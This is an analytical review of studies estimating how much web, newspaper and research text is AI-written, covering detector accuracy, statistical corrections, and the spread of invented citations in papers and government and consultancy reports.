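Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used a simpler design. Pew randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, ran open Pangram on them and counted every page that scored 0.2 or more. Samples of that size keep sampling error small, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points either way if the detector flags 10 per cent of a crawl's sample. But Pew did not correct for detector error. Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages in crawls older than ChatGPT,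 and Pew told readers that these probably included misclassified human writing.

Pew also ran 62,370 of the pages through a paid detector, Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of them. That sounds better than it is, because two detectors that call nearly every page human will agree most of the time whatever they flag. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

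Pew's kappa of 0.61 implies that the two detectors would agree on about 90 per cent of pages by chance. If they flagged similar numbers of pages, both flagged about 3.4 per cent, and another 4 per cent were flagged by only one. They therefore agreed on slightly under half of the pages that either flagged.

The overall shares were nevertheless close, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Pew chose the 0.2 threshold to make open Pangram's results match those of Pangram 3.3. But both detectors also show a similar rise over time, which the threshold does not explain. This makes the lowest figures from Visokay and colleagues' pilot less plausible.

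The two studies' results for English pages differ widely, with about a third for Visokay and colleagues and 10 per cent for Pew. Much of the gap arises because the studies count different pages. Visokay and colleagues calculate that open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 per cent of all English-language captures if they skipped the text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure, but 10 per cent is below the range, so at least 3 percentage points of the gap remain unexplained.

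### Estimating from word frequencies

Another method gives no verdict on any document. Weixin Liang and colleagues introduced it in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), a study of peer reviews at AI conferences. It treats a whole collection as a mixture of human and AI writing. If humans use a word at rate P, language models use it at rate Q, and the AI-written share of the text is α, the word's rate in the collection is

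(1 − α) × P + α × Q

Researchers estimate P from documents written before ChatGPT's release and Q from similar documents written by a model. They then find the α that best fits the frequencies of many words at once.

For example, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27.1 times as common in AI-edited text as in human text. If the word becomes three times as common in a collection as it used to be, then 3 = (1 − α) + 27.1α, where α is the AI-edited share, so α is 7.7 per cent. The equation has the same form as the detector correction, with the word acting as a very poor detector. Using thousands of documents makes up for that, but the method can't identify which of them a model wrote.

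Liang's group later applied the method to scientific papers in *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers* (2025). In 2026 Elazar and Antoniak analyzed research preprints using both word frequencies and Pangram's labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Agreement between these approaches would be stronger evidence than agreement between two classifiers, which are more likely to be wrong for the same reasons.

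The method assumes that human writing has stayed the same, but people who read a lot of chatbot prose may pick up its vocabulary. Suppose human writers now use "notably" twice as often as before. The same threefold rise then implies an α of 4.0 per cent, so the original estimate of 7.7 per cent was nearly double the true share. New models can also make the estimate too low. If the latest ones use the word only 10 times as often as humans used to, the true share is 22 per cent, but a researcher who relies on the old ratio will still report 7.7 per cent.

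Trained classifiers have a similar problem. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), the classifier Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. The increase could reflect AI use, human writers who now sound more like chatbots, or both. Testing on old texts can't show which explanation is right, because their authors had no chatbots to imitate.

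### Where the corrections can fail

Any estimate depends on what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of human abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. The paper treats these as false positives because a human wrote the originals, but Visokay and colleagues would count them as correct detections. The narrower definition is more useful to a forecaster, because a reporter who asks a chatbot to tidy up her own story is still an independent source. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24 per cent therefore includes many pages that have lost none of their value as evidence.

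A broad definition of "AI-written" also produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled them "AI". Including its "mixed" verdicts and accepting less confident ones made the false-positive rate about ten times as high.

Detectors can also become less accurate as AI tools change. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with it. Their method, which had detected nearly all of the older Wix sites, detected none of these. It also missed test sites that they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The paid version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a follow-up test, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.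 He and Govindan therefore used Binoculars and present their results as a lower bound.

Open Pangram has performed better than Binoculars. Across 19 sets of AI-written documents in *IdeaLens* (2026), it detected 81.8 per cent of the documents on average, and the paid Pangram 4 detected 97.3 per cent. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found a similar detection rate of 96.7 per cent for Pangram 4.1, with a false-positive rate that rounded to 0.00 per cent.

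Writers who want to avoid detection can lower these figures a good deal. The research group Epoch AI showed three recent models five passages by a human author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram 3.3 missed 10 per cent of the imitations, and 25 per cent of the scientific ones, although it had caught every text from a basic prompt. Of 200 *IdeaLens* documents reworked to look human ("humanized"), open Pangram caught none and Pangram 4 caught 78.5 per cent. Some missed texts are tolerable in an estimate for the web as a whole, but they matter much more to an analyst looking for planted material, because the people who plant it have the strongest reason to disguise it.

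Detector accuracy also depends on the length and language of the text. He and Govindan cite a test in which Binoculars missed 4 per cent of AI texts that were 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and 20 per cent of those that were 128 tokens long. Outside English, open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of the AI texts in Visokay and colleagues' benchmark, while Pangram 4 caught 71 per cent of the same texts. More than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages that none of their validation sets covered. As a result, their estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3 to 18.4 per cent when they varied the model's assumptions, while their estimate for English-only pages stayed within 1.4 points. Machine translation can also cause false alarms, and Pangram's developer noticed slightly more of them in version 3.3 on human text that had passed through Google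 Translate.

Running several detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays, and all seven wrongly flagged the same 18. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have wrongly flagged about three of the same essays at most. Detectors have improved since then, and Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 essays, which they had kept out of its training data.

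Visokay and colleagues checked whether the detectors made the same mistakes before combining them. Open Pangram and Binoculars both flagged 5,278 early English pages, close to the 5,422 expected if the detectors were independent. On AI text, though, the two tended to miss the same documents. Open Pangram and Pangram 4 overlapped even more. On one benchmark, Pangram 4 missed 36 per cent of the texts that open Pangram had missed but only 4 per cent of those it had caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their model because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Pew's second check also used a Pangram detector, so it probably missed some of the same AI text that open Pangram misses.

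## How much of the web and the press is AI-written, and whether it is worse

Published estimates of how much of the web is AI-written range from 10 to 74 per cent. Some of that variation comes from corrections for detector error, but most comes from differences in what each team chose to count.

The highest figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Law (2025), in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)*, reports that 74.2 per cent of the pages Ahrefs' crawler discovered in April 2025 contained some AI text. Graphite, a marketing agency, estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI mainly wrote about half of new articles. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled the Internet Archive and put the figure at 35 per cent of new sites. For the press, Russell, Karpinska and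 colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, found AI text in 9.1 per cent of articles from about 1,500 newspapers. The table also gives figures from Pew Research Center, Visokay and colleagues, and He and Govindan.

| Study | Sample | What counted as AI | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Crawled pages in all languages | Generated or revised text, corrected for detector error | August 2026 | about 24% |
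| Pew Research Center | Crawled English pages | Generated or substantially edited text, uncorrected | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages from that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Generated or assisted text | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | More than half of the text | Early 2026 | 49.9% |
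| Law | Newly found English pages, one per site | Any AI text | April 2025 | 74.2% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in 2026 | Most of the site's prose | January–July 2026 | at least 20.9% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Partly or fully generated text | June–September 2025 | 9.1% |

### Old pages, edited pages and different kinds of page

Crawls pick up many pages older than ChatGPT, which lowers the AI share. Pew's two figures come from the same crawl and differ only because one leaves out the old pages. If the 35 per cent figure applied to all newer pages and the older ones contained no AI text, newer pages would make up 29 per cent of the crawl. But Pew says only 10 to 15 per cent of pages have a publication date, so the 35 per cent figure is based on fewer than 1,500 pages. Dated pages are also more likely to be news stories and blog posts than pages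 such as business price lists.

A forecaster following this month's events reads mostly new pages, so the figures for new material are more relevant. Dolezal and colleagues counted a page as new in the month when the Internet Archive first saved it, though some of those pages were surely years old by then. They also ran the detector on only the longest paragraph of each page. Their figure of "35 per cent of new websites" therefore means that the detector flagged the longest paragraph on about a third of newly archived pages.

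The estimate depends even more on what counts as AI-written. Ahrefs classified 2.5 per cent of pages as entirely AI-written and 71.7 per cent as a mix of human and AI text, so about 74 per cent contained at least some AI text by its count. Law's breakdown by share of AI text implies that AI wrote more than 70 per cent of the text on about 14 per cent of all pages (or 18 per cent, if the breakdown covers all pages instead of only the mixed ones).

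Ahrefs' 74 per cent is the least trustworthy figure in the table. Other detectors find far fewer mixed pages. In Graphite's sample, which goes back to 2020, Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9 per cent of articles and GPTZero labelled 6.4 per cent as mixed. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between 6 per cent and Ahrefs' 72 per cent. Law gives no error rates for Ahrefs' detector, which may well be labelling ordinary human writing as mixed.

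Much of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the type of page counted. Graphite counted only articles and listicles that had a publication date and hidden markup identifying them as articles. Publishers often add that markup to attract search traffic, so the sample probably leans towards commercial blogs. Newspaper stories are also new articles, but the share containing AI text was about a fifth of Graphite's figure.

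### A plateau in new articles and faster growth overall

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles reached 36 per cent within a year of ChatGPT's launch and 48 per cent within two, and has stayed near 50 per cent since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that growth in the AI-written share of all pages sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

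A plateau among new pages is compatible with growth in the total, because new pages keep replacing older ones that people wrote. Suppose that site owners replace a fifth of all pages each year and that AI writes half of the replacements. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates imply that about 11 per cent of pages were AI-written in January 2025. From there, the share would rise in a year by

0.2 × (50 − 11) = 7.8 percentage points

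From 24 per cent, however, it would rise by only 5.2 points. Growth would slow down if the share of new pages were constant, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up.

Some of the acceleration is because Graphite's share was still rising before January 2025. If it averaged 35 per cent during that period, the same assumptions give growth of about 5.7 points a year before January 2025 and 6.5 after, which leaves most of the acceleration unexplained. Language doesn't explain it either, since growth on English-only pages also sped up, from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

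The most likely explanation is that AI text is spreading through pages that Graphite didn't count. He and Govindan found that AI-dominated sites were more often businesses, such as heating contractors, restoration services and clinics. Sites that switched to AI also publish faster. The Internet Archive captured new pages from them at 2.3 times the rate it had before ChatGPT, while the rate for other sites fell to 0.7 times its earlier level. If the web as a whole now adds pages faster, AI text can displace older writing faster without making up a larger share of new articles.

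Detection errors could still account for part of either trend. The real acceleration would be smaller if open Pangram now wrongly flags more human writing than it used to. Graphite's plateau could hide growth if publishers have learned to disguise their AI articles. Its three detectors each missed fewer than 5 per cent of articles by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had edited. In He and Govindan's study, the AI-dominated share of new sites dropped after peaking at 25.0 per cent in the first half of 2025, and they suspect that their detector was missing text from newer models.

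Graphite says publishers lost interest in AI articles because they do badly in search. Evidence from Bing offers little support for this. He and Govindan found that AI-dominated sites had a median rank of 12 in its results, compared with 11 for other sites.

### The forecast of 90 per cent

Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a prediction that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, and attributes it to a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency. That report, *Facing reality?*, dealt with deepfakes and law enforcement, and it repeated an estimate from experts that as much as 90 per cent of online content might be synthetic by then. Later accounts tended to drop the "as much as" and the "might", and to credit the estimate to Europol itself.

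The forecast was wrong by a wide margin for written pages. By August 2026, AI had written or revised about a quarter of crawled pages, and its share of new articles was about half. Even Ahrefs' count of pages with any AI text is below 90 per cent. However, the forecast also covered pictures, video and social media, which none of the studies in the table measured.

### Small sites, official sites and newspapers

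AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 27.5 per cent in the least central of their six tiers and 11.6 per cent in the most central, which includes the Internet Archive, the European Union and the *Financial Times*. The two least central tiers contain 70.5 per cent of pages and accounted for 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The difference between tiers barely changes when the researchers compare pages of similar length, language and domain ending.

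Domain endings show an even larger contrast:

| Domain | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

The two teams found different levels but the same order. Pew's .gov figure represents about five pages out of 669, too few to show whether AI use there has risen. Both .gov and .edu sites are almost entirely American, so their figures are weak evidence about official sites in other countries.

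Newspapers vary just as widely. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,507 articles and found AI text in 1.7 per cent of articles from papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 per cent of those from smaller papers. The average AI score also varied by subject, at 27.7 per cent for weather reports and 4.3 per cent for articles on conflict and war. Hearst's papers were below 1 per cent, while Boone Newsmedia's were above 15 per cent. Articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, reached 31.0 per cent, perhaps because small bilingual newsrooms use AI for translation.

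Emi and Spero, who developed Pangram, co-wrote the paper. In a check on 1,000 articles, GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4 per cent of those Pangram labelled human and 78.4 per cent of those it labelled AI. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed any use of AI, so readers would seldom have known about it.

An analyst who relies on official American sites will therefore encounter AI text fairly rarely. If she picks five .gov pages at random, the chance that AI wrote or revised at least one is about 26 per cent, on Visokay and colleagues' estimate. Even then, the AI's involvement may not matter much, because the statement is still the agency's. She has more reason to worry about uncaught errors that a model introduced into a report.

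For an analyst who relies on small local sites, the same calculation gives 80 per cent. The greater danger is that the five sites may not be independent of one another. He and Govindan found that, among sites with an identifier from Google's AdSense advertising programme, 17.3 per cent of the AI-dominated ones shared it with another site in the sample, compared with 8.8 per cent of the rest. The largest group had 18 sites, one payee and over 290,000 posts, and each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. Comparing advertising identifiers is an easy way to find such groups, even when their articles share no wording.

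A familiar web address is little guarantee of the quality of what a site now publishes. For example, the domain CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, Russell and colleagues found AI text in 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent of other articles in mid-2025. Guest contributors, including politicians and executives, used it far more than staff columnists. AI text also gets into stories that reporters write themselves, through quotations. Pangram classified one *Calexico Chronicle* article as human-written, but it contained an apparently AI-generated quotation that someone had probably supplied to the reporter.

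### Whether AI text contains more errors

Dolezal and colleagues surveyed American adults, and about three quarters said they were seeing more false information as AI content spread. The paper's shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110 per cent, so at least one is wrong. To test whether false information was increasing, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini extract up to five checkable claims, such as dates and statistics, from each of their archived pages. Fifty paid annotators then looked for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims marked "refuted".

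Error rates did not rise as AI text became more common. The correlation across months was −0.19, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). The test was too small to justify the paper's conclusion that factual accuracy may not be a present concern.

Each annotator checked five articles, so the study covered at most 250, or about eight articles and no more than 38 claims a month. If human pages got 5 per cent of such claims wrong and AI pages got 10 per cent wrong, the overall error rate would rise from 5 to 6.75 per cent as the AI share grew from zero to 35 per cent. With 38 claims a month, chance alone would typically move the rate by more than 3 points. The expected correlation between AI share and error rate would be about 0.13, but with 33 monthly samples it would have to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant. The test would therefore probably fail to detect a difference even if AI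 pages were wrong twice as often as human ones.

It would also miss the kind of invention language models are known for. An annotator who looked up the 850 employees of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals would have found no reliable source that mentioned them and marked the claim as lacking evidence, but only "refuted" claims counted as errors. Published refutations are less likely to exist for obscure subjects, where analysts depend most on a single page.

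Russell and colleagues compared the two kinds of text directly and got a very different result. They reviewed 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. Small papers use AI most and have fewer editors to catch mistakes, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the direct comparison is the better evidence of the two.

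Both results can be right. Pangram labelled 5.2 per cent of the newspaper articles as fully AI-generated. If 41 per cent of those contain a hallucination and 5 per cent of all other articles do, the overall share of flawed articles rises from 5 to only about 7 per cent. That increase would be hard to see in a monthly average, yet the AI articles would account for nearly a third of the flawed ones. The null result is therefore not a reason to trust a particular AI-written article.

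### Variety and tone

Dolezal and colleagues found clearer changes in what pages are about and how they sound. They measured variety by using a model to turn each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the lists. Months with more AI text had more similar pages (a correlation of 0.47, p = 0.004). AI pages were also 33 per cent more similar to each other than human pages were (average scores of 0.070 and 0.053).

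Both scores are low on a scale where identical pages score 1, because most random pairs of pages are unrelated. The difference may also come from subject matter. If AI writes a disproportionate share of business pages, AI pages will resemble each other even if AI has not made accounts of the same event more alike. Researchers would have to compare human and AI articles about the same events to test for the loss of variety that would hurt an analyst.

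Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in how often pages link to other sites or in how repetitive their text is. They also found no significant loss of variety in style, although 83 per cent of survey respondents believed there had been one. They measured style crudely, by comparing which three-character sequences appeared in the first 2,000 characters of each page. Pew looked for particular habits in pages published since ChatGPT's release, and found that between early 2023 and early 2026 em dashes became about twice as common and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly three times as common.

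The strongest result concerned tone. A program that rates text as positive, neutral or negative gave AI pages an average positive score of 0.70 and human pages 0.34, and positive pages became more common as AI text became more common (a correlation of 0.56, p = 0.0003). The program was trained on tweets and scored only the first 500 characters of each page, where businesses are likely to praise themselves, so the difference may be smaller across full texts.

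Still, if AI pages grew from none of a collection to 35 per cent of it while people's own writing stayed the same, the average score would rise from 0.34 to 0.47. Analysts who track public mood with similar programs could easily mistake that for rising optimism.

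## Invented references in research papers and official reports

Invented references are easier to detect than the invented statistics and quotations that appear in newspapers. Public databases list most scholarly works, so a checker can usually find out whether a cited work exists, but nobody keeps a complete list of true statistics or genuine quotations. Hallucinated citations are therefore one of the few kinds of AI-generated falsehood that researchers can count in large numbers. These counts are particularly relevant to analysts, who rarely look up a report's footnotes and tend to assume that somebody else has.

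### Why models invent references

A language model without a search tool predicts references word by word, like any other text, instead of looking them up. It can easily produce surnames from the field, a year, a title in the field's usual vocabulary and a well-known journal, but the exact combination that identifies one paper is much harder to predict unless that paper appeared many times in its training data.

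Invented references often contain some real details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, cites one with a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. In a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the fabricated references always combined a real journal with a non-existent article. They were also more likely than genuine references to include a hyperlink (18 per cent against 5 per cent).

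If this account is right, models should invent more references when their training data contains less about the works requested. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, from structural engineering to biomedicine, and searched three databases for the 69,557 references they produced. All ten models invented more when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works, which other texts have had less time to mention, than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser reports rates of 74.1 per cent for recent works and 55.0 per cent for foundational ones. The finding that models invented more for recent works is more reliable than the exact rates, because only 42 per cent of all the references failed to match, and the overall figure could not be lower than both rates if they covered all the references.

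Earlier studies that Naser reviews had similar results. GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29 per cent on less familiar disorders. In a test of four models, the fabrication rate exceeded 80 per cent for prompts about lower-income countries. Analysts are most likely to ask a chatbot for help on thinly covered subjects like these.

Overall rates of invented references in Naser's test ranged from 11.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (48.8 per cent). These figures are somewhat too high because they include near matches, most of which were real. Naser checked 75 near matches and found that 71 were real, as were 8 of 75 references with no good match. The rates are also a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, because the models were tested without web search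 and newer ones have since replaced them.

When Naser asked the same questions without requesting references, the models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers. He concludes that models invent references because they are asked for them, not because of an intrinsic tendency. But someone writing a policy paper needs references and will ask for them, and a model told to provide evidence will usually provide some, whether or not any exists.

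### How they get past authors and reviewers

Authors don't always know that their citations need checking. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports a warning from Casey Fiesler, a professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, that a model can insert fabricated citations while completing or repairing a paper's LaTeX code (the typesetting language that many scientists use). An author who found every source by hand could therefore still publish a fabricated citation.

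Reviewers mostly judge a paper's argument and don't check its references. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, contained invented citations, although three or more reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, the AI-detection company that found the citations, thought that about half of these papers were largely AI-written. People presumably wrote the rest themselves and used a model for little more than the references.

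Invented references have recently become more common at other conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every 2024 and 2025 paper from three leading conferences on language technology and found invented references in nearly 300 of them. The share of papers affected rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025. At the main American conference on computing education, the number of invented references rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

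Checks for phantom references can also produce many false positives. The computing education audit began with 464 suspicious references, but manual checking confirmed only 30 as hallucinations. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported a phantom rate of 17 per cent in 50 surveys of research on language models. The second version checked the papers' source files and lowered the rate to about 0.14 per cent, because most of the supposed phantoms came from errors in extracting and classifying the references. When real phantoms are this rare, most flags can easily be false, as with AI-text detectors.

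### Zhao and colleagues' audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by measuring how often references fail to match any known work, rather than judging individual references. They attributed the increase since ChatGPT's release to language models.

The researchers extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. They found matches for 95.1 per cent. They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent, and cleaned up badly extracted titles, which cut it to 1.54 per cent. They looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clear record there or whose titles were cited consistently by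 several papers.

Some references still matched nothing, even in papers older than ChatGPT, because of formatting glitches or works that no catalogue lists. That share stayed fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so the team used it as a baseline:

invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1.0 per cent of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4 per cent do now, for example, models invented about 0.4 per cent of them, though nobody can tell from this which ones. The team made the comparison with a regression for each of four collections:

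| Collection | Papers | References | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints in physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (preprints in biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (preprints in social science, law and the humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
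| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10 per cent sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, these collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total. Its count must have been scaled up from the sample, since 0.27 per cent of the sample's references in an average month would be fewer than 800. The high SSRN rate also needs some caution, because if 767 references are 1.91 per cent of the month's total, that total was only about 40,000, roughly a tenth of SSRN's monthly average in the data.

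Invented references increased fastest from mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suspect the cause is AI search tools and research assistants, which assemble citations from live web pages. Whatever the cause, web access has not ended the problem.

### Thinly spread and seldom caught

The invented references are mostly spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few with wholly fake bibliographies. On arXiv, the proportion of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the proportion with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Readers therefore can't avoid invented references by avoiding papers that look bad.

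A prominent researcher's name doesn't show that a reference is real either. The identifiable researchers named in invented references had published 68.8 per cent more than those named in comparable real ones. Papers containing invented references had less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had 62.1 per cent fewer earlier papers than authors in a matched group.

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, and by August 2025 about 2.2 per cent of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. But the moderators don't set out to check references, and most manuscripts get through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of invented references pass moderation and appear on the site.

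Editing and peer review also seldom removed invented references from the papers that journals published. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure doesn't measure everything that journals catch, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to check. Readers can't rely on a journal's prestige either. The top tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates of invented references and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones, but across the wide middle range the rate had no clear relation to a journal's standing.

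### How far to trust the estimate

Subtracting a baseline, like the correction for AI-text detectors, works only if the error rate stays the same. If authors now cite more material that catalogues miss, the share of unmatched references would rise even if none were invented. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. However, fields that use AI heavily may also cite more work that is recent and poorly catalogued, and the filter for non-academic entries may not remove all of it.

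Other errors make the estimate too low. The audit checks titles only, so a real title with invented authors counts as genuine. In the Google Scholar step, the team accepted any title that several papers cite, so an invented title counts as genuine if enough authors copy it.

Zhao and colleagues think their figures are very likely a lower bound, but a large audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, makes that less certain. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the two. Topaz and colleagues examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. In 2025, one in every 458 papers contained at least one. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central works out to one invented reference for every seven papers. Even allowing for papers that contain several, that is roughly forty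 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found.

Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, the standard identifiers for research papers, which excluded nearly a quarter of the total. Invented references may well be concentrated in that quarter, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole fortyfold difference. Some of the excess that Zhao and colleagues found could be real works missing from the catalogues. The evidence that invented references are increasing is much stronger than the evidence for how common they are. By Topaz and colleagues' stricter count, the share of papers affected rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

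### Reports that other people use as evidence

A research paper's conclusion may still hold if one of its fifty references is invented, but in government and consultancy reports, an invented reference is sometimes the only support for a claim.

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required applicants for teen pregnancy prevention grants to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its notices cited seven references in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organisations challenging the rules, looked them up and found that two of the articles did not exist. Three more listed real authors, but the journals named had never published the articles. Those authors had published similar articles elsewhere, but these didn't support the claims, and one was about sexually transmitted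 infections in adults with multiple partners.

The policy depended on this evidence. By law, three quarters of the programme's money must go to approaches that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, but HHS conceded in the notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". In August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that he halted the new rules. He did not explicitly find that HHS used AI. But if someone did ask a model for studies supporting an untested idea, it would produce references much like these, because it would have no real studies to draw on.

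In May 2025, the news site NOTUS found that the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health cited studies that do not exist. The White House blamed formatting, and officials replaced references but kept the report's conclusions. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases of AI-generated text or citations in official documents, including one from South Africa.

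KPMG's October 2025 report on AI described companies that were supposedly already serving customers with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traced the report's 45 references and judged five accurate and twelve too vague to identify. The other 28 loosely matched real web pages, usually with a paraphrased title or the wrong author.

The claims were less sound than the references. Of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify, 12 supported the passage that cited them, 7 partly supported it and 14 did not. The source for a claim about AI agents at a Japanese railway was a 2019 press release that didn't mention AI. The "agents" in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human.

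The bank UBS, Transport for London, Switzerland's national railway and Britain's health service told the *Financial Times* that a KPMG report on AI use in business had misdescribed their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG then withdrew the report, which had also misquoted the firm's own research. It put the share of chief executives who call AI a top investment priority at 55 per cent, when the real figure was 71 per cent (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*). The lower figure weakened KPMG's case, which suggests carelessness more than intent. The report's customer survey didn't rely on the bad references, but its examples of companies using AI agents did, and a forecaster of AI adoption would have wanted those examples most.

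Two Deloitte reports cited works that do not exist. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found such references in the firm's 2025 review of an Australian welfare compliance system. Deloitte refunded part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model but kept the recommendations. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes the other case, a plan for a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors. The plan cited invented studies under real researchers' names to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland, found the false citations. Deloitte promised to correct them and stood by its findings, although the conclusions about cost-effectiveness had lost some of their support.

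### Errors without proof of AI

Deloitte admitted using AI, but other organisations have not, and a wrong reference alone doesn't show that AI produced it. In November 2026 GPTZero said it had found hallucinated references in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. According to Tech Times UK, these included 15 of the 89 references in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy by Accenture's African arm and IE University in Spain. The paper also cited a study for the claim that AI could detect a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1 per cent accuracy, but GPTZero said the study was about Africa.

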